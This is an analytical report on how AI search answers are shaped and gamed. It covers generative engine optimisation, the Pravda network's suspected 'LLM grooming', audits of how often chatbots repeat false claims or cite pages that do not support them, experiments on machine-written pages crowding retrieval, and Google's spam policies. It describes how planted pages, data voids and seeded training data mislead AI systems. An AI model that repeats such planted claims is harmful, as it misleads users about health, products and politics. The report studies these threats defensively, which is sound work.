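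At least one claim in the sales pitch goes beyond the evidence. A speaker at the same event said that 84% of AI citations went to publishers. The figure appears to come from Muck Rack, a public relations software company, which found that 84% of citations went to *earned media*, meaning coverage a company does not pay for. Journalism made up only 27% of cited sources.

Digiday's *How a German publisher JV is turning LLM visibility into a premium brand buy* describes a similar product, GEO Brand Impact, sold by a joint venture of German publishers. Many publishers now prefer to block AI crawlers by default and then open selected material, such as routine daily news, but not exclusives or paywalled investigations. This is a reasonable way to protect a business, but if publishers also open their sponsored pages to the crawlers, AI systems will have easier access to a newspaper's adverts than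 to its best reporting.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to influence AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the articles were probably intended for language models, and called this practice *LLM grooming*.

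The low readership suggests that the network may be writing for chatbots, but they are unlikely to have been its original audience because it started in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This shows that at least one pro-Russian propagandist had the idea of influencing AI, but not that the network's operators were acting on it.

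*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reports NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asked about it neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumed it was true, and a "malign" prompt tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claims in a third of their answers.

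*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. In April 2025, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions in Manchester and Bern, and repeated each question four times in each city. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. They argue that Pravda sites turn up because of data voids.

A third test, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026), deliberately targeted such voids with questions about claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly anywhere in the mainstream press. Two recent models repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers.

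| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | GDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 10 chatbots | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each with neutral, leading and malign prompts | 13 yes-or-no questions | Contested or false claims in known data voids |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 128 from each model |
| Repeated or supported the claim | 34% | 5% | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
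| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% | – |

The percentages in the fourth row measure different things. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it also urged caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. GDI's figures include answers that attributed the claim to the Russian government or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

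The wording of the prompts also mattered. When NewsGuard asked *why* Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* Zelensky had banned it, and none of the answers linked to a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. People do ask leading questions, so NewsGuard's wording isn't unrealistic. But NewsGuard's overall rate also includes prompts designed to produce misinformation, which makes it a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see.

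NewsGuard's rate also doesn't show that the Pravda network caused the errors. The exact rate was 33.55%, or 151 of the 450 answers, but only 56 answers linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those were debunking it. At least 95 of the answers that repeated a false claim had no such link. Some of these may have come from the two chatbots that never cited sources, but the other chatbots could have found the same claims elsewhere, since the network copies its material from other sources.

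Data from Alyukov and colleagues show even more clearly that supporting false claims and linking to Pravda sites are separate problems. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but never linked to a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links. Only four of those 34 answers used the links to support a false claim, though about a third of the other 30 presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports.

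Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the links to Pravda because the links appeared only in answers to the ten narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The other three questions concerned well-known claims that reputable media had debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to Pravda. If the network had successfully groomed the models, they reason, its sites should have appeared for all kinds of questions.

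This is good evidence about where the sites reach chatbots, but weaker evidence about intent. A network that wanted to influence chatbots would also succeed mostly where it had no competition, so deliberate seeding and data voids could both contribute. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes grooming as a possible attempt to target data voids, and Lawfare also treats both seeding and voids as real. Alyukov and colleagues reply that such a campaign would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates everything. That counts against careful targeting, but it doesn't rule out a cruder plan to publish so much that some of it fills a data void.

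GDI's results support the view that voids are the main weakness. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral variously confirmed the claim, attributed it to the Russian defence ministry, added a warning, and said there was no evidence. Many of the models' sources in GDI's test were state-aligned outlets outside the Pravda network, including the news agency TASS, which Claude used, so a reader misled about Volnoye would have been misled even without grooming.

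The evidence is weaker for grooming in the strict sense, which would change what a model learns in training. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. It found about 40,000 English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release of the archive contains roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

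A small share can still matter on an obscure topic. When the researchers gave a Llama model the opening of an article from the Russian broadcaster RT about laboratories in Ukraine, it completed the text almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model couldn't reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages. The researchers couldn't test most Pravda articles, which are newer than the model, so their results don't establish their prediction that these pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. The Pravda network may also reach AI systems through Wikipedia, which they often retrieve. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites there.

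### How much of this is harmless?

Much of what agencies sell as GEO would be worth doing even if language models didn't exist. Google says that ordinary SEO practices remain the foundation, and advises website owners to offer valuable, unique, "non-commodity" content. This roughly means content that readers couldn't find on many other pages. A garden centre that follows this advice would publish the results of its own weedkiller trials instead of another general guide to clover. Google profits from having better pages to search, but readers benefit from them too.

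Tian and colleagues found that most uncited pages lacked the information the user wanted, and that nearly a quarter had technical faults. Adding the missing answer or making the text load properly makes a page more useful, which raises its chance of being cited. Axios puts the main news first, an old rule of journalism that helps people in a hurry as much as it helps a model that reads only the top of the page.

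The same techniques work equally well for bad publishers. Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. On many of its pages, the text appears only after a script runs. Common Crawl's bot doesn't run scripts, and the archived pages that DFRLab checked were empty. A competent GEO consultant could fix this for Glassbridge as easily as for a hospital, so even an accurate count of the companies buying GEO wouldn't measure how much of the web is getting worse.

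If honest organisations avoid writing for AI systems because they consider it disreputable, they leave the data voids to people who don't. A health agency is also doing GEO when it publishes a clear page about a new supplement in the words parents use to ask about it. Without that page, the seller's account may be the only one an AI system can find.

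## How reliable is knowledge drawn from the web through AI answers?

Nobody knows how many web pages people write for AI systems, but researchers can check the answers that readers get. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and most checked whether the cited pages supported the answer and came from reputable sites. Few checked whether the answer was true, which usually takes an expert.

### Do the cited pages support the answers?

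The largest of these audits, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), covers 7,583 overviews collected in March and April. A language model split each overview into claims, about 13 on average, and compared each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked adequate support: 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although its source described a flyby.

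The 11% is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate. The researchers couldn't read posts on sites such as Facebook and YouTube, and many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited such posts. If the posts supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Some of the other unsupported claims were weather forecasts that had changed by the time the researchers downloaded the pages.

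Support was highest for health, at 94.8%, but that figure rests on only 74 overviews, all for trending searches. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much less support in *Does the Citation Matter?*, for which they put 3,611 health questions to Google in September. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of realistic health conversations, and averaged 44 words. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with a citation, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

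The two audits' results differ partly because long questions about a particular patient are harder than trending searches. Xu and colleagues also used a looser test, accepting a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against its own citations. The statements in the Agnoli audit were also longer, at about seven per overview, so one unsupported detail could probably make an otherwise supported statement fail.

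The results for chat assistants fall between these. In the second half of 2025, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked (*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, 2025). They worded each claim in six ways, three as a sceptic might and three as a believer might.

| | Questions | System | Claims or statements that cited pages support |
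|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | AI Overviews | 89% |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Debunked claims | Perplexity | 86% |
| | | GPT-5 | 85% |
| | | GPT-4o | 83% |
| | | Qwen Chat | 74% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | AI Overviews | 57% |

A supported claim can still be false, so Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. They used GPT-4.1 for the grading, and its grades matched doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades matched one another. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. However, 89% of the lost accuracy points were for omissions, and the criteria were meant for longer chatbot answers, so these scores look worse than they are. In emergencies, 94.9% of overviews gave the right urgency for seeking care. But doctors had listed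 specific mistakes to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews on those questions contained at least one. One such mistake was suggesting blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

The accuracy of an overview was unrelated to how well its citations supported it. Overviews without citations were about as accurate as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer mostly from its training and then look for pages that fit, though they couldn't test this. Whatever the reason, a reader who finds that a cited page supports one statement has learned little about whether the rest of the answer is right.

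### Who wrote the sources?

Excluding unrated sites, Vykopal and colleagues rated between 71% (GPT-5) and 86% (Perplexity) of the sources as credible and only 0.7–2.3% as not credible, with the rest in between. But the more pages an assistant cites, the more likely a conversation is to include a bad source. GPT-5 cited about 20 pages per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included a disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, about three quarters of the roughly 130 citations of such sites led to Russian propaganda outlets, including the Pravda network.

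These models are now old, and newer ones may choose better. GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of the 600 conversations. In those, 86% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 70% in the others. The model decided when to use this mode, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews use better sources than ordinary search. Aral and colleagues found significantly more low-credibility sources in AI search. But Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732 for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for sites on the first page of ordinary results. Xu's team attributes the conflict to the broad categories that Aral's team used to rate sites.

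The comparison also depends on which ordinary results are counted. Xu and colleagues found that half of the first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. But the top three ordinary results were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources, and the top five were about equal to them. Agnoli and colleagues compared health overviews with the top five results and found that the overviews' sources were slightly worse on four of six measures, with more commercial health sites and fewer universities and government bodies. Since people mostly read the first few results, it is fairest to say that the overviews' sources and ordinary results are close in quality.

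A site's reputation doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote a given page. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, labelled about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages they tested as AI-generated. The share ranged from about 7% for ChatGPT to more than a quarter for Copilot.

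Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the true share that were AI-generated would be about 23%. Some of these pages may be accurate, since Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the text was correct.

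### A broadcaster's test of false stories

The most recent audit led by a broadcaster is more favourable to AI. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports a test in which the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

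Some of the questions assumed the false story was true. Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery in June, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. According to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), every chatbot caught the falsehood. In 2025, a similarly loaded question from NewsGuard about Truth Social fooled most of the chatbots tested. The difference may be a sign of progress, but two questions are too few to establish it.

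The NPR test is useful because it compares chatbots with what people would otherwise use. An error rate of 5% or 11% means little unless we know how often people make mistakes when they read the search results themselves, and the citation audits don't measure that.

### What the audits can't show about optimisation

None of these audits isolates the effect of optimisation, because researchers don't know which cited pages were changed to win citations or what the answers would have been without those changes. Among the 45 studies in the survey, Martinez found none in which a technique had a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether AI systems find a page. The errors the audits found could therefore come from model mistakes, poor pages, deliberate gaming or all three.

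Checking citations also misses the main way optimisation does harm, which is that a dishonest publisher puts a false claim on a page and a model repeats it accurately. The check can catch errors the model introduces, but not errors already in the source. Answers that cited the planted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol for their invented details would have counted as fully supported.

### The same question, different pages

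Readers can't easily learn which sites lie behind AI answers, because the sources vary so much between systems and from one occasion to the next. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the sources of three Google products, AI Overviews, Gemini and ordinary search results, for 7,439 queries. They measured overlap by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of pages that two lists share divided by the total number of different pages in both. Overlap with ordinary results averaged 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.16 for Gemini, and overlap between AI Overviews and Gemini averaged 0.11. For two lists of ten pages, 0.18 means that they share about three pages and 0.11 means about two.

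Ordinary search engines also have little overlap with each other, though. On a related measure that gives more weight to the top of each list, Google's ordinary results overlapped less with Bing's (0.14) than with those of AI Overviews (0.23). Search engines have long returned different pages, but few people noticed because most used only Google.

The bigger change is that AI search varies more in the sources it returns when a query is repeated. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same 100 queries twice at the same time, the similarity between the two sets of sources was 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. In lists of ten, that means about nine, eight and six shared pages. Trivial edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", reduced the similarity of the sources by 29% for AI Overviews and 14% for ordinary results. The wording of the overviews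 tended to change along with their sources.

Schulte and colleagues, whose audit Martinez reviews, followed four systems for 45 days and found an average similarity of 0.34–0.42 between the sources cited on one day and the next. Repeating a question within a day gave similar figures, so most of the variation probably comes from chance rather than new pages. The sources change more over longer periods, as Kirsten and colleagues found when they compared AI Overviews two months apart.

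Companies also change their systems without telling anyone. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, cite data from the analytics company Promptwatch showing that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% in the three weeks up to 7 August to 0.52% a week later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why. Anyone relying on an audit from July would have had no reason to suspect that ChatGPT had almost stopped citing one of its main sources.

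Different sources can lead to the same answer, as when ten gardening books all give the same advice about clover. But answers do sometimes change, as Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, suggests in the title of its first report on its chatbot tests, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. A careful reader might therefore ask two systems, or ask one system twice, and trust whatever the answers have in common. How well this works depends on whether the pages behind the answers are independent.

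### When five pages agree

Suppose a dog owner wants to know whether a new weedkiller is safe for dogs, and starts with even odds that it is. An AI answer cites five pages that all say it is safe. Suppose each page would say so with probability 0.8 if the weedkiller were safe and 0.2 if it were not. One such page then multiplies the odds that the weedkiller is safe by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

If the pages are independent, the odds after five pages are 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. This is why agreement between sources is usually such strong evidence.

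Now suppose one author researched the question and the other four copied the result. The copies would match the original whether it was right or wrong, so they add no evidence. The odds are 4 to 1, so the probability that the weedkiller is safe is 80%.

It gets worse if somebody has a reason to manufacture agreement. Suppose that, if the claim were false, there would be a 0.3 probability that the manufacturer had planted all five pages. Otherwise the pages are independent, as before. The probability of five pages agreeing on a false claim is then

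0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2⁵ = 0.3002

and the probability of five pages agreeing on a true one is

0.8⁵ = 0.3277

If the dog owner starts from even odds, reading the five pages raises the probability that the claim is true only slightly, to 0.3277/(0.3277 + 0.3002), or about 52%.

The manufacturer might also plant pages if the product were safe. If the probability of planting is 0.3 in either case, the probability that the claim is true rises to 64%, still far from 99.9%. Even if the manufacturer plants pages for a false claim with a probability of only 0.01, five agreeing pages make the claim 97% likely to be true, so the chance of being misled is about 30 times as high as with independent pages.

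Finding more pages doesn't solve the problem. If the manufacturer would plant ten pages as readily as five, ten pages that all call the weedkiller safe give only a 26% probability that it is. Ten honest authors who are each right 80% of the time would rarely all agree, so perfect agreement looks suspicious. A single page that the manufacturer couldn't have influenced, such as a report from a veterinary school, helps much more. If that page and the original five all say the weedkiller is safe, the probability rises from 52% to 81%.

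The probabilities here are invented, and a real reader would struggle to estimate them. But AI answers make it harder to judge whether sources are independent, because they put the links behind a single summary. Low overlap between the pages that different systems cite doesn't show independence either, since two systems can cite ten different addresses that all repeat the same press release.

An AI answer can also link to more pages than actually support it. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner and cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that claim.

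### Machine-written pages in the search results

The supply of independent sources may also shrink over time, because AI-generated text can end up among the sources that AI systems retrieve. The best-tested version of this concern is *retrieval collapse*. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions and ten pages from Google's results for each. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, write 20 articles per question by combining some of the original pages and adding keywords, as a content farm might. They added the articles to the pool one at a time. After each addition, two ranking methods chose the top ten, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them. The ranking methods were BM25, a standard word-matching formula, and GPT-5-nano itself.

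| Machine-written share of the pool | Share of the top ten (BM25 / GPT-5-nano) | Answers correct (BM25 / GPT-5-nano) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 68% / 68% |
| 33% | 43% / 45% | 69% / 70% |
| 50% | 68% / 76% | 69% / 71% |
| 67% | 81% / 80% | 68% / 70% |

Both ranking methods favoured the machine-written articles. When 20 of the 30 pages in the pool were machine-written, the methods put about eight of them in the top ten, while a random choice would have put in between six and seven. The preference is clear but smaller than the word "collapse" suggests.

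The answers did not get worse, and the machine-written articles were more likely to be correct than the originals (67% against 52%), probably because each drew on several pages. Yu and colleagues argue that this accuracy only makes the system look healthy while it relies less on human writing. That could matter for corroboration, because 20 articles made from the same 10 pages contain no new evidence but can look like 20 more sources that agree.

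In a second experiment, a model wrote articles and then replaced some of the facts with plausible errors. When half the pool consisted of these altered articles, they made up 24% of BM25's top ten, while GPT-5-nano excluded nearly all of them. The model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited them, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 66% with BM25. The questions came from a public collection of ordinary searches, so the models may well have learned many of the answers in training, which would have helped them detect the errors in a way that would not be possible with a new product.

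The experiment shows that this kind of crowding out can happen, but not that it has happened on the web. Real search systems use many more signals, and the web isn't limited to 30 pages per question. Pangram labelled 16% of cited pages as AI-generated, well below the levels at which machine-written articles took over the top ten. Allaham and Diakopoulos also took only one snapshot, so their data can't show whether the share is rising.

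### Answers that become sources

AI systems also cite reference works that other AI systems wrote. The best-documented case is Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 and produces with its own model. Klonick and DiResta report that it appears not to have updated any article since 24 April 2026. In August, more than 13,000 suggested corrections were still waiting for review, and its articles did not record that SpaceX had gone public or that the actor Vincent Pastore had died. AI systems kept using it. By one estimate, they have cited it about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini relied on Grokipedia more than Google's ordinary results did for questions about members of the US Congress and their rivals.

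In another case, Allaham and Diakopoulos found 28 apparently AI-generated pages from factually.co, a website that calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that accuracy is hard.

An error in an AI answer could be copied to a website, then repeated in the answers of other AI systems. Each stage would add a page that seems to confirm it. There is good evidence that AI systems cite machine-written reference pages, but how often errors spread this way is unknown. The 356,000 citations are also given without a total, so they could be a tiny fraction of all citations.

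*RAG Collapse* (2026) tested a narrower version of the loop with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In its simulations, answers collapsed when a model retrieved articles it had written. On the web, models probably retrieve other models' articles more often than their own, but the effect of this has yet to be tested.

### Optimised pages in the training data

Developers train new models on web text, including pages written to influence earlier models. A claim that enters a model this way is harder to trace than one from a search, because the model can repeat it without citing anything. In the health audit, overviews without citations were about as accurate as those with them, which suggests that this route could matter. If much of an answer comes from training, cleaning up the search results would fix only part of the problem.

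This loop has the weakest evidence of the three. Yu and colleagues cite research on *model collapse*, in which models get worse when they train on the output of earlier models. But that research mostly concerns closed loops, where generated text repeatedly feeds back into training, whereas real developers mix in other data and filter it. It also concerns machine-written text in general, not optimised text specifically. The Pravda articles that DFRLab found in a public training archive are a closer match, but their effect on new models is still unknown.

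Publishers have good reasons to block AI crawlers, but doing so may leave AI systems with less reliable material, on average, for both training and retrieval. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*, that appeared regularly in Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews but never in Gemini's sources. All 21 block the crawler setting that Google uses for Gemini. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites are more likely to block AI crawlers than sites that spread misinformation.

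### Visits that publishers lose

All of these sources depend on somebody doing the original work, such as testing the weedkiller or attending the court hearing. Many websites that pay for this work earn their money from visitors. Xu and colleagues found display adverts on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited.

Agarwal and Sen measured the effect on visits in a randomised experiment. In early 2026, they recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension, which removed AI Overviews from Google's search results for some participants and left the results unchanged for the others. After two weeks, they found that when an AI Overview appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary links to other websites by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. Clicks on adverts did not change. Links inside the overviews made up for little of the loss, since they accounted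 for only about 8% of all clicks.

How much traffic a website loses depends on how often overviews appear for the searches that lead to it. Suppose a gardening magazine gets 10,000 visits a month from Google, and overviews start to appear for the searches that bring in half of those visits. If it loses 39.8% of the visits from that half, it is left with about 8,000.

Google has claimed that the remaining visits are of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this. Visitors in both groups stayed on the websites for about as long and were just as likely to leave at once. Participants also didn't rate their searches as better or easier with overviews than without them, though a two-week study with a survey at the end may not capture small time savings.

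The experiment is strong evidence about clicks because it randomly assigned who saw the overviews. It didn't measure how publishers respond. They may report less, charge readers, sell licences to AI companies or find other income, so the effect on original reporting is an inference from the lost visits.

The inference is still worrying because the loss of visits doesn't affect everyone who writes about weedkillers equally. A manufacturer benefits when an AI answer recommends its product, even if nobody visits its website. A magazine that tests products for its readers earns nothing from being summarised unless an AI company pays it. Manufacturers therefore have a growing reason to publish, while independent testers have less. In the five-page example, the report that helped the dog owner most was the one the manufacturer couldn't influence, and lost visits are most likely to remove pages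 of this kind.

### Which questions are most exposed?

AI answers are safest to trust on questions that many people answered independently before anyone wrote for AI systems, and where nobody gains much from a wrong answer, such as when clover flowers. A model has probably learned the answer in training, and a false page would have to compete with hundreds of good ones. Answers about well-known political falsehoods can be fairly safe too, despite the strong motives for spreading them, because journalists have debunked them so often. This may be why the chatbots did well in the NPR test.

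Answers to local questions are more vulnerable to poor sources. Among the claims that Vykopal and colleagues tested, credible sources supported 81–87% of the assistants' claims about health but only 53–67% of those about local matters. Fewer reporters cover a town than a country, and some local reporting is in languages that the assistants may search less well.

Breaking news is vulnerable for the first few hours or days. Google seems to recognise this, since Grossman and colleagues saw AI Overviews for only 4.8% of queries that had begun trending in the previous five days. The boxing match was among the queries that did get one.

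Many good pages cover common illnesses, but there may be none that answers a question about an unusual combination of drugs and symptoms. In the health audit, answers to the simplest questions earned 77% of the points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 36% for the most complex, though the doctors' criteria for simple questions were also easier to meet. The overviews gave no sources for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

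Answers about what to buy are probably the most vulnerable to manipulation, especially when the product is new. When little else has been written about a product, the seller often supplies the information, and a buyer may not discover a mistake for months. Someone who asks whether a weedkiller launched last month is safe for dogs may get a fluent answer with five citations that all trace back to its manufacturer.

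## What can search companies, publishers and regulators do about it?

A manufacturer can spend an afternoon writing five pages that call its new weedkiller safe for dogs, while a veterinary school would need months to find out whether it is. A good remedy makes it harder to gain the same visibility by gaming AI search than by improving the content, without putting much of the burden on honest publishers.

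Any remedy also needs a way to tell gaming from improvement. Google's spam policies are mostly based on purpose. For example, publishing many pages is abuse if the primary aim is to manipulate rankings, but a ranking system can't observe aims. Martinez suggests looking at the text instead, specifically at whether it is true, whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, whether it discloses commercial interests, and whether it hides instructions to the model. Software can search for hidden instructions, but truth is much harder to check, which is why search relies on proxies.

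### Google's rules for AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google extended the definition of spam in its policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), the company wanted to make clear that the policies apply to all of its search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the change added no new rules but confirmed that the existing ones, on matters such as keyword stuffing, paid links and mass-produced pages, also cover AI answers. Google may lower the rank of a site that breaks the rules or remove it from the results.

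Google announced its guide for website owners on the same day. The guide recommends original content and lists things owners can ignore, such as special text files for language models, splitting pages into small chunks, and rewriting text for AI systems. It describes fake mentions on other websites as less helpful than they might seem. It also warns that making a page for every query a model might generate breaks the rules if the main purpose is manipulation.

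If this advice is right, it saves honest publishers money. The part about rewriting is somewhat doubtful, because all six models in the experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues favoured reviews that contained the query's key terms. But the experiment didn't test Google's own search.

How well a penalty deters gaming depends on what the offender can lose. Suppose a trick costs c and earns V if it succeeds. The search company catches it with probability p, in which case the offender earns nothing from it and also loses L in ordinary traffic. On average, the trick is profitable if (1 − p)V − pL is greater than c, or

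p < (V − c)/(V + L)

The Fudan researchers paid $14 for their posts. Suppose that a successful attempt is worth $1,000. An established shop with $9,000 of search traffic to lose then profits on average only if its chance of being caught is below about 10%. Someone who posts from a throwaway account has no traffic to lose, so they profit on average unless the search company catches more than 98.6% of attempts.

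By contrast, if Google wrongly penalised 1% of honest shops of this size, the average loss across all of them would be $90 per shop, several times the price of the trick.

### What enforcement has changed

Google released spam updates in March, June and August 2026, and a fourth by early October. The August update ran from the 18th to the 21st (Google, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Google's third spam update of 2026 hits every language and region* (2026), Google hadn't disclosed what any of the first three targeted, or whether the August update addressed manipulation of AI answers. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, relays reports that the August update mainly caught mass-produced AI text. Some conspicuous spam survived the earlier updates. Nineteen days after the June update ended, Google Finance was still showing invented stories about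 company earnings from a domain registered to a foreign notary's office.

There is better evidence on "best of" lists in which companies rank themselves first. Ray's *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* examined AI Overviews for 100 business software queries on three dates between April and June 2026. The overviews cited self-promoting lists 323 times, but in 224 of those cases (69%) they did not recommend the list's publisher. For example, one overview cited Pylon's list of help-desk software, which ranked Pylon first, but recommended three competitors from the list, Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, instead of Pylon.

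Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that the share left out had risen from 69% to 83% by October. Ray concludes that Google now separates the pages it cites from the companies it recommends. The increase supports this, but there is no comparable figure from before the supposed change, and Google may never have recommended little-known companies often. Ray also earns money by helping companies that Google has demoted.

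If Ray is right, companies that publish this kind of list to promote themselves now end up advertising their competitors, which is about the best result a remedy could have. But it may harm small companies. Well-known companies that published such lists were often recommended anyway, apparently because many other websites mentioned them. A small company with a better product would be left out along with the spammers.

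Competition law limits what Google can do about sites that rent out space. Google usually assumes a new page is as good as the rest of its domain, so a casino advert on a medical site can rank well. Google can respond with a *manual action*, a penalty that follows a human review. Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), which followed talks with the European Commission, these penalties stopped affecting search results in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) on 30 August. In those countries, Google may instead rank the rented section separately from the rest of the site.

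Google worries that a broad reading of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, could stop it from dealing with real threats. But ranking the section separately removes exactly the advantage the advertiser paid for, and does little damage if Google misjudges an honest partnership. It is a weak deterrent, though, because an advertiser who gets caught loses only that advantage.

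### Posts on other people's websites

Google's penalties apply to websites, so they work badly against people who post on someone else's. If Google demoted a gardening forum because of fake recommendations, it would punish the forum's honest members, and the person who wrote the fakes could move to another forum. Its policy on rented space exempts forums and comment sections. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools &amp; More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October Google extended its advice on preventing user-generated spam to cover tools for publishing shared pages, generated content and web apps. The platforms still have to police what their users post. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites the Cornell Tech experiment with altered Reddit pages as evidence that this is difficult. Google's rules also have no direct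 effect on what ChatGPT retrieves.

Reddit says its AI catches 25,000 spammy posts a day, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many the AI misses.

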